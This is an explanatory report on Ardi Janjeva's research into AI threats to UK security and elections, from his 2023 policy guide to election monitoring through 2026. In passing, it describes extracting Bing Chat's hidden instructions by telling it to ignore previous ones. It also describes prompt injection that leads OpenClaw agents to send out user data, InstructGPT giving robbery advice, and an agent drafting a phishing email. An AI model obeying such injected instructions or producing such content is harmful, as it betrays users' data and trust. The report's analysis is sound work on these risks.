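# Ardi Janjeva on AI-enabled threats to elections and national security

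## Who Ardi Janjeva is and his 2023 guide for UK policymakers

Ardi Janjeva is a security researcher in London who studies how states, criminals and careless organisations can cause harm with artificial intelligence, and what the British government can do about it. Much of his work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. People can use it to make deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show someone saying or doing something they did not) and to run influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape what a population believes or how it votes. He writes nearly everything with co-authors. His later reports build on *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, an August 2023 guide for UK policymakers that he wrote with Mulani and other colleagues.

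Janjeva was a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, where he set up the programme on technology and national security. With Alexander Babuta and Marion Oswald, he wrote a 2020 RUSI study of AI in UK national security. In July 2022 he moved to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to work at its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). He was a research associate there when the 2023 guide came out and later became a senior research associate, according to the institute's biography. LLRX, a site for legal researchers, lists him in the same post beside an article on AI agents that he co-wrote in 2026.

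### What CETaS does

The Turing launched CETaS in June 2022 to inform UK security policy with research on new technology. It had support among officials from the start. Paul Killworth, then the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, called it "an innovative approach", according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). The subjects listed on the University of Aberdeen's *Join the CETaS network* page include intelligence analysis, behavioural analytics and autonomous cyber defence, so CETaS advises the security services on their own use of AI as well as its use by others. The Turing's Defence and Security Programme supported the 2023 guide, which carries the usual notice that the views are the authors' own. The guide's advice reflects some of this closeness to the security community, recommending that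 the community have strong representation whenever government deals with AI industry bodies. The guide also recommends that officials talk separately to groups that represent workers, such as unions.

CETaS's longer reports usually draw on expert interviews, closed workshops and published literature. The guide is lighter, with no methods section, and takes its evidence from published research and cases in the news. Five named readers commented on drafts.

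### A guide organised by stages

Janjeva wrote the guide with Rosamund Powell, also of CETaS, and with Jess Whittlestone, Nikhil Mulani and Shahar Avin, who worked for or with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank concerned with extreme risks. They judged the UK "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI. They thought that if the UK delayed, either the risks would turn into widespread harm or fear of them would put people off useful systems.

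Janjeva and colleagues wrote when specialists could not agree on which AI risks mattered most. Some stressed present harms such as biased decisions, others the future dangers of very capable systems. Janjeva and colleagues compared this unfavourably with climate science, where most experts agree on the main dangers even if they dispute the remedy. They worried that the most vocal people, often in industry, would set policy in the meantime. To get around the disagreement, they sorted risks by when they arise in an AI system's lifecycle, which they divided into three stages. Developers first design, train and test a system, then they or others deploy it and people start to use it, and over the longer term AI spreads through society. They argued that governments should act at the stage where a risk first appears, and limit the damage only where prevention has failed.

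The guide openly acknowledges that its scheme does not measure risks or compare them with one another. An official who can fund only one programme could not use the scheme to decide whether to address, say, unfair benefit decisions or AI-designed toxins.

Four risks arise during design, training and testing. Developers may train on personal data without people's knowledge, a concern that led Italy's privacy regulator to open an investigation of ChatGPT in March 2023. Attackers may exploit weak security, as researchers did when they got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore the previous ones. Repeated training runs use a great deal of energy. Finally, a model may emerge with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, or may pursue goals its designers did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. For example, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model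 fine-tuned to be helpful, harmless and truthful, still gave a user detailed advice on committing a robbery. One hypothesis is that it had seen too few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative regardless of the consequences.

The guide's sources for this stage vary in quality. The InstructGPT case comes from a research paper, but the figure for GPT-4's size, 1.8 trillion parameters, comes from a post on the blogging site Medium. OpenAI had not published a figure.

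Once a system is in use, it can cause accidents if it meets inputs it cannot handle, if its goal differs slightly from the intended one, or if its operators cannot monitor and control it. People may also misuse it on purpose, for example by using a drug-discovery model to design toxins. A less obvious problem is that some uses tolerate less error than others. An advertising algorithm that makes a user 5 to 10% more likely to buy something is worth running, and at worst the user ignores an advert. If a public body allocates social care with an equally rough algorithm, a person may go without care.

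The longer-term risks can arise without any single failure or misuse, because AI changes who has power and what their incentives are. Janjeva and colleagues single out its effects on jobs, discrimination, public debate, stability between states and the concentration of wealth. Concentration of wealth reinforces itself because money buys computing power, which makes better models, which attract users, whose data improve the models further.

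For each stage they list policy tools, grouped under three goals.

| Stage | Better visibility | Good practice | Incentives and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Reports on models to government; outside audits; contact with industry bodies | Risk management guidelines; design standards; training methods that protect privacy | Independent checking of AI systems (assurance); research funding; registration or licensing of developers |
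| Deployment and usage | Shared records of incidents; bounties for finding flaws | Checklists before release and monitoring after it; public demonstrations and citizens' assemblies | "Red lines" for some uses; export controls; legal liability |
| Longer-term deployment and diffusion | Measures of job losses, of global AI progress and of public attitudes | Watermarking and detection of AI content; competition-law exemptions for work on safety; training for officials | Screening of foreign investment; public computing power; redistribution of AI profits |

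### Deception from training to public debate

Deception is a good test of the scheme because it arises at every stage. During training, a model may become able to deceive, persuade and manipulate people. The tools for this stage are tests by outside auditors before release and reports to government on what the model can do. If nobody deals with the capability then, Janjeva and colleagues expect malicious users to exploit it once the model is available. The tools at that point are monitoring, a shared record of incidents, and bounties paid to outside researchers who find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

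Over the longer term, the damage extends to what they call epistemic security, a society's ability to act together on reliable information while adversaries try to undermine debate. Information technology can weaken it by spreading falsehoods, by drawing attention away from important issues, by sustaining echo chambers and by letting bad actors imitate trustworthy sources. Their examples come from the early stages of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The Republican National Committee illustrated an imagined second Biden term with AI-generated scenes of an attack on Taiwan and martial law in American cities, and Ron DeSantis's team mixed real pictures of Donald Trump and Anthony Fauci with crude AI-generated ones. Because both examples came from within American politics, they warn against treating the problem as foreign interference alone.

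The guide lists fewer tools for the later stages of risk. At the last stage, the only ones aimed directly at false content are watermarking (a mark in AI output that identifies it as such) and software that detects AI authorship. The concrete suggestion for these is that the UK could fund small pilot projects. None of the enforcement measures for that stage address false content. This fits the argument for acting early, but it also left a government that had to hold a general election by January 2025 with few tools against fakes already in circulation.

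### The three policy goals

Janjeva and colleagues put visibility first because companies hold most of the information about what advanced models can do and often have little reason to share it. They wanted developers to tell government what a model is for, how much computing power was used to train it, how it performs in tests and what data it learned from. A central register would hold summaries of this information. They preferred direct evidence of capabilities to proxies such as the number of parameters, since future models might be more capable despite being smaller.

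Officials who can see the risks are then better placed to promote good practice. Much of the existing guidance came from companies or universities, and critics complained that it either served industry's interests or was too theoretical to use. Government could broker guidance that avoids both problems. Rival developers may also avoid sharing safety information for fear of breaking competition law, so one proposal is that ministers might grant an exemption for that purpose.

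Janjeva and his co-authors set the goal of incentives backed by enforcement because they judged that good practice alone would often not be enough. The softer measures include research funding and access to public computing power, while the harder ones include liability for damage and a licence to develop high-risk systems. Because licensing could take many years to set up, they suggested starting with a register of developers, like those for companies that handle civilian nuclear material. They also wanted "red lines" around critical infrastructure and said autonomous agents should have no place in running the power supply or the nuclear deterrent. These agents, still a novelty in August 2023, generate and work through their own sequence of tasks until they reach a goal.

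In theory, each goal supports the next. Visibility gives officials the authority to define good practice, and an agreed practice gives regulators something to enforce. But if companies have little reason to disclose what their models can do, government may need enforcement before it can get that visibility.

They thought assurance was one area where the UK already had an advantage. CSEP (2025), an Imperial College London centre that studied the assurance market with CETaS, reported that defence and security organisations strongly recognise the need for assurance but vary widely in how much progress they have made.

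The guide reached readers outside government. CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023) summarised it for a legal audience, and BlueDot Narrated's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* is an audio version for people taking BlueDot's courses. Janjeva kept to the same goals in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, which he co-wrote later in 2023, and in his later case for sociotechnical evaluation, which tests how people use a model and the conditions around it as well as what the model can do.

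### UK law in 2023 and since

When the guide appeared, the UK had no law on advanced AI. A government white paper that year proposed a "pro-innovation" approach based on principles and stressed the need to avoid deterring investment. Meanwhile, the prime minister and other senior ministers were talking abroad about AI safety and preparing the first global summit on it. Janjeva and colleagues saw these as different messages and attributed the difference to a lack of clarity about what the risks were.

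As of early December 2026, the UK still has no law requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for independent testing. The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs more than 100 technical specialists to test advanced models, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The institute is a large step towards visibility, but it lacks the legal backing envisaged in the guide.

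Ministers have legislated, or proposed to, on narrower matters. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan pointed to a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that the amendment is meant to help government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow. This is close to the incident sharing that the guide recommended, but it may go much further. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere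 in the world and test their products.

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law that would make frontier AI testing a general legal duty. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his reasoning that American and Chinese companies dominate frontier development, and that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict the country's access to their products. Constantin's report for The Next Web, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026), summarises his position in its headline.

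Reynolds's objection concerns the weakest point in the guide. Its central advice is to act where a risk first arises, which for the most capable models is usually abroad. Janjeva and colleagues listed this gap between the country that develops a system and the country that uses it among the main problems for global policy. They proposed that the UK try measures at home, evaluate them, and use the results to argue for international rules. Reynolds doubts that the UK can take the first step, because he fears a company might keep its newest model out of Britain. Janjeva and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem, in which companies win concessions from governments eager for their investment.

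## The 2023 report on generative AI and national security

In December 2023, four months after the guide, Janjeva and four co-authors published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023). The report, longer than the guide and narrower in subject, examined generative AI both as a source of threats to UK national security and as a tool for the security services. Alexander Harris and Sarah Mercer worked in the Turing's Defence and Security Programme. Alexander Kasprzyk was a mathematician at the University of Nottingham, and Anna Gausen was a doctoral student who studied the effects of recommendation algorithms.

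### Fifty participants and two case studies

Between June and September 2023 the team held interviews and focus groups with 50 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They chose participants for their knowledge of the subject (purposive sampling) and found more through those participants (snowball sampling). In October CETaS held a closed half-day workshop on language models and terrorism. The team also reviewed published research and studied two AI systems, one that compiles dossiers from the web and one that simulates village life. They acknowledge that the team lacked a legal specialist.

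A study like this is a good way to learn what worries well-placed people and why, including officials who might not speak on the record. It cannot show how common a view is among experts or how often a harm occurs. Snowball sampling also tends to bring in people who know one another and may share assumptions. Janjeva and colleagues usually write "many interviewees" or "several" without giving numbers, and because the interviews are anonymous, readers cannot judge how much a speaker knew at first hand. For example, they report that many interviewees considered accidents and misuse by well-meaning people a bigger threat than adversaries, which is informed opinion and not based on a count of incidents.

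### Old threats, amplified

Janjeva and colleagues argue that generative AI mostly amplifies existing threats. Fraud, disinformation and child abuse images all predate the technology, but criminals can now produce them faster and in greater volume, so they reach more people. The team hoped this view would calm talk of "unprecedented" dangers and direct attention to where AI makes a real difference.

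The UK government's 2023 assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, contains almost the same judgement. Officials thought that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. They also thought it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. Unlike the officials, Janjeva and colleagues put no end date on their claim, which makes it harder to test. They left open whether AI would eventually enable kinds of cyberattack that even the best attackers had not thought of. The agreement between the two documents lends the judgement some support, but the documents are not fully independent, since CETaS interviewed government officials.

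A version of the argument was still current in 2026. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. This is a weaker claim than the 2023 one, because attackers can pursue old goals by new means. AI agents are the hardest case for the 2023 view. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes the risks of greater autonomy as "qualitatively new", because a small misunderstanding can turn into an irreversible action on a real system. A chatbot that makes the same mistake only produces bad text, which the user can ignore.

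Mistakes also tend to harm attackers less than defenders. If a model writes malware that fails or makes an unconvincing deepfake, the attacker loses little and can try again. If an intelligence agency acts on a similar error, it could cause a serious security breach. The same tool may therefore be good enough for criminals but not for the people trying to stop them. This argument is weaker where an attacker cannot easily check or repeat the work. Janjeva and colleagues recognise that this is true of biological weapons, since a novice could not tell whether a chatbot's instructions were right and would still need laboratory skills.

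### Improper AI adoption

The report's most distinctive idea is improper AI adoption, which means acquiring or using AI in a misguided way that creates a security risk without hostile intent. Security agencies learned to look for enemies when few people had access to the most dangerous technology. Now that almost anyone can use a powerful model, people who are just trying to work faster can also cause harm. Janjeva and colleagues feared that excitement about AI would push organisations to adopt it before it was ready.

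Interviewees were most concerned about critical infrastructure. Many thought generative AI fell well short of the reliability that safety-critical systems need, and one called the idea of putting ChatGPT into nuclear command and control "dumb". Operators in these industries are usually cautious, but their suppliers may use AI to draft designs and emails, which could introduce errors into the infrastructure that are hard to trace to their source.

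Janjeva and colleagues drew a lesson for public services from the Post Office scandal, in which the flawed Horizon accounting system supplied the main evidence for prosecuting more than 700 postmasters. Horizon was not AI, but the case shows how much damage an organisation can do when it trusts a computer over the people it accuses. In one of their smaller examples, sellers on Amazon offered AI-generated foraging guides that misidentified safe and deadly mushrooms. In another, Amnesty International used AI-generated pictures of police brutality in Colombia, apparently to protect real protesters, but the pictures showed the flag's colours in the wrong order and risked discrediting its reports.

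A concept that covers both nuclear command and mushroom books does little to help officials set priorities, and none of these examples is a national security failure caused by generative AI. Still, the UK government also listed "insecure use and misuse" among the most significant risks and warned that one large organisation's inappropriate use of AI could cause cascading failures. Most of the experts CETaS consulted thought unintended harms received too little attention, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*.

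### AI in intelligence analysis

Janjeva and colleagues wanted the security services to use generative AI as an assistant. They saw a role for it at every step of intelligence work, from deciding what to look for to briefing decision-makers. In one American military test, an AI tool took 10 minutes to complete a request for information, a job that can occupy several staff for hours or days. Analysts can also use a model to generate counterarguments, which may help a team whose members agree too readily.

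Kenneth Payne, a professor, tried a similar role-play with a model whose training data ended before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In the role of an intelligence analyst, the model produced an assessment that an invasion would be risky for Vladimir Putin, who might succeed at first but struggle to achieve his long-term aims. Janjeva and colleagues place this near the middle of expert opinion at the time. The result is modest, because one exchange cannot show how often the model would be right and because part of the assessment, that Putin's beliefs and tolerance for risk would affect his decision, is true of almost any leader considering a war.

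Part of the case against relying on these tools came from inside the intelligence community. The chief data scientist of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, had written with Richard Carter that agencies should treat a language model as an "extremely junior analyst" whose work someone more experienced needs to check. They did not expect anyone to trust models with final intelligence reports for the foreseeable future.

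People may not check a model's output properly if they trust it too much. Janjeva and colleagues cite research by Talboy and Fuller, which found that people tend to take a model's fluent language as a sign of competence, and this can make them reluctant to challenge it. Too little trust is also a problem, since analysts may then ignore useful results. The team recommends mandatory training and explicit on-screen warnings about accuracy.

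UK law raises a separate difficulty because agencies collect digital intelligence under warrants that expire, after which they must delete the material. They can remove a record from a database, but training spreads a record's influence across a model's parameters, leaving no single entry to erase. Janjeva and colleagues recommended research on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. The problem is most serious if an agency trains a model on the material it collects, and less so if the model only searches a database that staff can still edit. The team had no lawyer, and this part of its analysis rests largely on one interview with someone from industry. The campaign group Privacy International later raised a related concern in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), which concludes that the Investigatory Powers Act, the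 law specific to this kind of work, leaves serious gaps on AI.

### A dossier compiled by an agent

To see what an agent could do for an analyst, the team tested llm_osint, a program on the code-sharing site GitHub that gathers intelligence from public material. The user names a person, and the agent searches the web for basic facts such as age, education and job. It then uses what it has found to write more specific questions and searches again. It might look up a politician's voting history or reviews of a celebrity's recent work. Once the dossier is ready, the user can ask for a CV, a psychological profile or a phishing email that appears to come from someone the person trusts.

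The program required no coding skill and recovered from some of its failures. When a search about a man's pets returned his age instead, the agent detected the error and tried a more explicit query. It did less well when it found two figures for one person's Instagram following, 2.6 million and 8.4 million. It reported them as a range and missed that the lower figure was several years old. The team thought a human analyst would have noticed this.

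An attacker could use the same program. The team asked it for a phishing email to Alan Turing, and it produced a courteous wartime letter from an invented Cambridge professor who wanted Turing's methods for attacking the Enigma cipher. The professor gave Charles Babbage as a referee, though Babbage had died in 1871, four decades before Turing was born. Turing would have spotted this at once. But such errors matter less to a fraudster who sends thousands of letters than to an analyst, who may mislead a minister by letting one into a dossier.

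Janjeva and colleagues give no error rate for the program and did not compare it with a human analyst, so their test cannot show whether it saves time once the time spent checking its output is included.

The other case study shows how small errors build up. Language models played the residents of a simulated village called Willowbrook. After two characters discussed breakfast, the system recorded for one that they had agreed on pancakes and for the other that they had already eaten them. Later events built on both versions. The team concluded that such systems were, for now, better suited to assisting people than to directing them.

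### "Too unreliable" in 2023 and in 2026

When the report came out, Janjeva said generative AI was "too unreliable and susceptible to errors" for the highest-stakes uses, UKAuthority reported. He and his colleagues meant uses where the system itself makes a decision, or where an agency must be able to explain the system's reasoning to those who oversee it.

The models behind Willowbrook, the newest of which was GPT-4, are a poor guide to what current ones can do, and official attitudes have changed too. Before leaving office in 2024, the Sunak government promoted another CETaS report, commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, on using AI to support national security decisions. Privacy International found in 2026 that intelligence agencies appear to use AI in many ways, almost entirely in secret. In the United States, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not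 wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes further in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warning that without change the American intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises it.

Janjeva's emphasis has moved in the same direction. An April 2026 CETaS report still treated reliability as a limitation of current AI, but it urged the government to speed up adoption and lower the barriers to public sector use. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) quotes Janjeva's warning that a country that waits for the effects of AI to appear will lose its "strategic advantage".

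The 2023 report's mild caution about everyday analysis is therefore out of date. Its verdict on the highest-stakes uses is harder to assess. Ratcliffe's remarks show that an agency is willing to accept more risk, but not that the tools have become reliable enough to make the highest-stakes decisions. Outsiders have little way of finding out whether they have while agencies keep their use of AI secret.

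### Rules for agents, red lines and a register

Agents need stricter rules than chatbots because they act on what the model produces. Janjeva and colleagues imagined teams of agents monitoring public sources around the clock, but warned that agents lacked the common sense that helps people avoid dangerous mistakes. They set four requirements for agents that the UK security community commissions:

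- A person must stay in the loop, and the design should follow guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a software security organisation, on limiting an agent's autonomy.
- The system must record the agent's actions and decisions.
- Someone must document what the system could do in the worst case.
- Warnings about the model's output must appear at every stage, from commissioning to deployment.

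They also repeated the guide's call for red lines, applying it wherever AI could take irreversible actions without a person's approval. They thought the argument might extend to policing and criminal justice. Some interviewees trusted operational staff to respect such limits, while others doubted that senior officials under pressure to cut costs would. One interviewee objected that red lines can backfire if government cannot defend them in the long term, and preferred standards that evolve with the technology. Janjeva and colleagues broadly accepted this objection outside the highest-risk settings, provided testing and reporting worked well.

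The report also develops the guide's idea of a central register. The register would now hold model cards and system cards, which describe how a model or a complete system works and what its limits are. Janjeva and colleagues asked the new AI Safety Institute to create it so that officials in any department could look up a system before deciding to use it. The institute has since published findings from two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It covers trends across advanced models, but an official choosing a product would need details of that product.

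### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In January, Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva (2026) predicted in *Emerging Technology Trends to Watch in 2026* that AI would become more autonomous during the year. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened later that month. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which links a model such as Anthropic's Claude to a user's messages and files, remembers earlier sessions and can run commands on the user's computer. Janjeva wrote an article about Moltbook and OpenClaw with Carolyn Ashurst and Rick Hennessy, also of the Turing (beSpacific, *Agentic AI in the Wild*). CETaS published it on 12 February, and LLRX reprinted it as *Agentic AI in the Wild*.

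They argue that users' behaviour makes the risks of agents much worse. Posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or plot in private caused alarm, but people were behind many of the most popular ones. Some had given their agents provocative prompts, and others had posted directly while pretending to be agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but an investigation found only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents each.

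Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents on Moltbook over nine days. They found that 28.7% of the content touched on safety themes, and report that governance, economies and organised religion emerged spontaneously within three to five days. The claim of spontaneous emergence is doubtful because they describe Moltbook as a site where humans cannot post directly, while Janjeva, Ashurst and Hennessy cite evidence that some people did. The 28.7% figure also needs care, since a post about security is not necessarily an attack.

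A misconfigured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses, and the site's creator, Matt Schlicht, said he had written none of the code himself. OpenClaw has a deeper problem because an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can take actions, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page, and the agent may follow them and send out the user's data.

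The 2023 requirements would have helped only in part. Keeping a person in the loop assumes that the person is careful, and people caused much of the trouble on Moltbook. Logs would help investigators trace the instructions an agent had followed, but they would not record people who posted without an agent. Records of a user's conversations with an agent are also worth stealing, and the 2026 article cites Jamieson O'Reilly's proposal to treat them as sensitive data. People installed OpenClaw despite the warning in its documentation that no "perfectly secure" setup exists. Janjeva, Ashurst and Hennessy put more weight on making agents secure by default, which protects people who never read the documentation. Users can add protections themselves, such as running the agent on a separate computer, but many of these make the agent much less useful.

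The security community can impose these rules on agents it commissions, but in 2023 Janjeva and colleagues could only suggest that it encourage open-source developers to adopt them. OpenClaw is open-source, and its users run it on their own machines.

The 2023 report described amateur experimentation as a form of improper AI adoption and attributed its risks mainly to overconfidence and the fear of missing out. Moltbook resembles this kind of experimentation, but by 2026 Janjeva, Ashurst and Hennessy had added mischief as a cause, because some users provoked or faked alarming behaviour to see how the world would react. Training and warnings are unlikely to stop people who already know what they are doing.

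## Forecasts about AI in elections and what happened

Interviewees for the 2023 report on generative AI and national security raised disinformation more often than any other risk. Voters in the UK, the US, India and the European Union were all expected to vote the following year. The report's few pages on the subject are the fullest treatment of elections under Janjeva's name. He does not appear to have made a signed or quoted statement specifically about elections. When Tech Monitor quoted him on the report, he was talking about how unreliable the technology was for security work.

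### How AI could help an influence operation

Janjeva and colleagues expected different kinds of fake content to be more convincing together than apart. A video of a politician giving a speech that never took place might not fool many people by itself, but it would be more plausible alongside audio of the politician taking reporters' questions and news articles about what the politician supposedly said. Propagandists could also put false audio over real pictures, or slowly build a false history of someone they want to discredit.

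Janjeva and colleagues also expected AI to increase the quantity of propaganda. Influence operations tend to push a small set of fixed narratives, so a model is much more useful to them for producing masses of content that support those narratives than for inventing new ones. Janjeva and colleagues drew on *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a joint report from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, which forecast that language models would become easier to use, more reliable and cheaper to run. The report expressed high confidence that propagandists would find the models useful, but uncertainty about how they would use them.

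Propagandists could also tailor messages to individuals, which used to require too many staff. They could fine-tune a model on data about which posts their targets respond to, or have it write as a member of a minority community they know little about.

Experiments gave some support to these fears. In one, people were only slightly better than chance at telling news articles written by GPT-3, a 2020 model, from real ones. In another, by Stanford researchers, people became more supportive of policies such as carbon taxes after reading AI-written texts about them. But the participants read the texts because researchers asked them to, and a propagandist would first have to find readers.

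The last concern was timing. Fact-checkers need time to identify and rebut a fake, so one that appears in the last hours of a campaign may go unanswered until people have voted. Shortly before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, videos with AI-generated voices of politicians spread on social media and messaging apps. In October, a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, circulated on the first day of the Labour Party conference. PoliticsHome thought the Slovak and Starmer fakes were not very hard to spot, but some people believed them.

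### Making content and spreading it

Many people interviewed for the report doubted that generative AI would transform influence operations. A government official said it "does not actually help you with the hard parts" of running a large campaign. A state still needs the infrastructure to publish its material and reach the right people. Janjeva and colleagues concluded that AI may help produce false content but not necessarily distribute it.

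They also doubted that AI would make influence operations harder to detect. The people who shut these operations down usually look for suspicious behaviour, such as links between accounts, rather than judging each post by its content, and better-written posts do not hide those links. They thought the existing approach might need "tweaking rather than radical transformation".

The argument about detection has held up less well than the one about distribution. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) warns that AI-driven bots can now imitate human behaviour and adopt different personas. If accounts behave like unconnected people, investigators lose some of the clues they relied on in 2023.

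### CETaS's election monitoring

CETaS tracked the use of AI in elections in four later papers, none of them by Janjeva. Sam Stockwell, a colleague who had commented on a draft of the 2023 report, wrote all four, alone or as lead author.

| Date | Paper | Authors | Elections covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election* | Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton and Bishop | 112 national elections since January 2023 |
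| September 2024 | *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections* | Stockwell | UK, France and European Parliament |
| November 2024 | *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections* | Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran | Major elections of 2024, including the US |
| November 2025 | *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* | Stockwell | Elections during 2025 |

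In the May 2024 briefing, Stockwell and his co-authors found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 elections and no clear evidence that it had changed a result, TechInformed reported. They saw a broader risk to democracy from a "degraded and polarised information space" and from deepfakes used to harass people online.

The UK campaign that summer produced 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The French and European Parliament elections produced 11 between them, Europarabct reported. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* reports that most of the viral fakes in the UK came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. The US campaign had far more viral AI disinformation, though still a moderate amount, according to Gilbert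 + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. DIGIT reported that bot farms posed as American voters, but that the researchers again found no measurable effect on the result.

Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, explained these findings to MPs in January 2025. He said there were few AI-made falsehoods compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message. He cited Janjeva's 2023 report to support the point that new models make realistic falsehoods easier to produce, which widens the threat to include politicians, influencers and ordinary voters as sources, alongside hostile states.

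Stockwell also described harms that would not show up in an election result. Some voters could no longer tell whether campaign material was authentic. People made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom said it distressed them. Stockwell feared that more cases like these could discourage women from standing for office.

He also warned the MPs that deepfakes might be used to keep people away from the polls. That November, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), a review of the year's elections, included attempts to reduce turnout among the new threats, along with financial scams and attacks that feed false data to chatbots. For example, on the eve of Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video circulated of the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal, according to The Week's *Believe it when AI see it*. Janjeva and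 colleagues had worried about this kind of last-minute release. Connolly won, but the result can't be used to measure how many people the video kept at home.

A chatbot can also mislead voters without a propagandist. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) describes a 2025 test in which the Dutch data protection authority used several chatbots as voting advisers. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots named one of the same two parties as the best match. Some parties hardly ever appeared, even for voters who shared their positions. This fits the 2023 report's idea of improper AI adoption better than its account of elections, which is mostly about deliberate deception.

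### The Dutch election of October 2025

The Dutch parliamentary election is a useful test of the claim about distribution because researchers looked for any AI-made image in the campaign, including ones that deceived nobody. They collected more than 65,000 posts from 3,448 political accounts over six weeks, used software to flag possible AI images and then checked these by hand. They confirmed AI images in 845 posts, or 1.3% of the total, according to the *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025 Report* (2026) by the Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory (HEIO), a group of five organisations that monitored the campaign.

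Although the percentage was low, some of the images were widely seen. A Facebook page supporting Geert Wilders, the leader of the far-right PVV, became the most popular political page in the Netherlands and drew 74 million views between June and October. Journalists had already found that two PVV members of parliament were creating and sharing its AI-generated content. The page sometimes published dozens of new images a day, many of them attacks on migrants, minorities and political opponents. This closely matches the 2023 forecast of masses of content supporting a few fixed narratives.

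Production and distribution are also hard to separate in the page's case. Its audience came through Facebook, not from the image generator. But because new images cost almost nothing to make, the people running the page could try many of them, learn from the reactions which ones would spread, and make more like those.

On Facebook, posts with AI images drew about 23 times the median engagement of other posts. Posts without AI did better on TikTok, and AI images had no statistically significant advantage on Instagram or X. HEIO could not determine whether Facebook users preferred the AI images or the platform's algorithm favoured them.

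Other people in the campaign used older distribution methods. Over about a month, around 23,000 accounts from Vietnam liked posts on the page of Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. On X, 550 accounts from Nigeria, Ghana and Ivory Coast reposted Dutch political content, much of it far-right or polarising. HEIO could not link the X accounts to a state. These networks support the official's point that a campaign still needs infrastructure.

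Platforms removed none of the content that HEIO reported through their official channels. The pro-Wilders page came down only after journalists found dozens of death threats against Timmermans on it and his party filed a criminal complaint.

### Russian and Iranian campaigns in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how each found an audience.

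The Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a front organisation, the Social Research Center, whose local employees produced much of its published research themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But they used it mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

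The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. They had much more success when an established outlet distributed their work.

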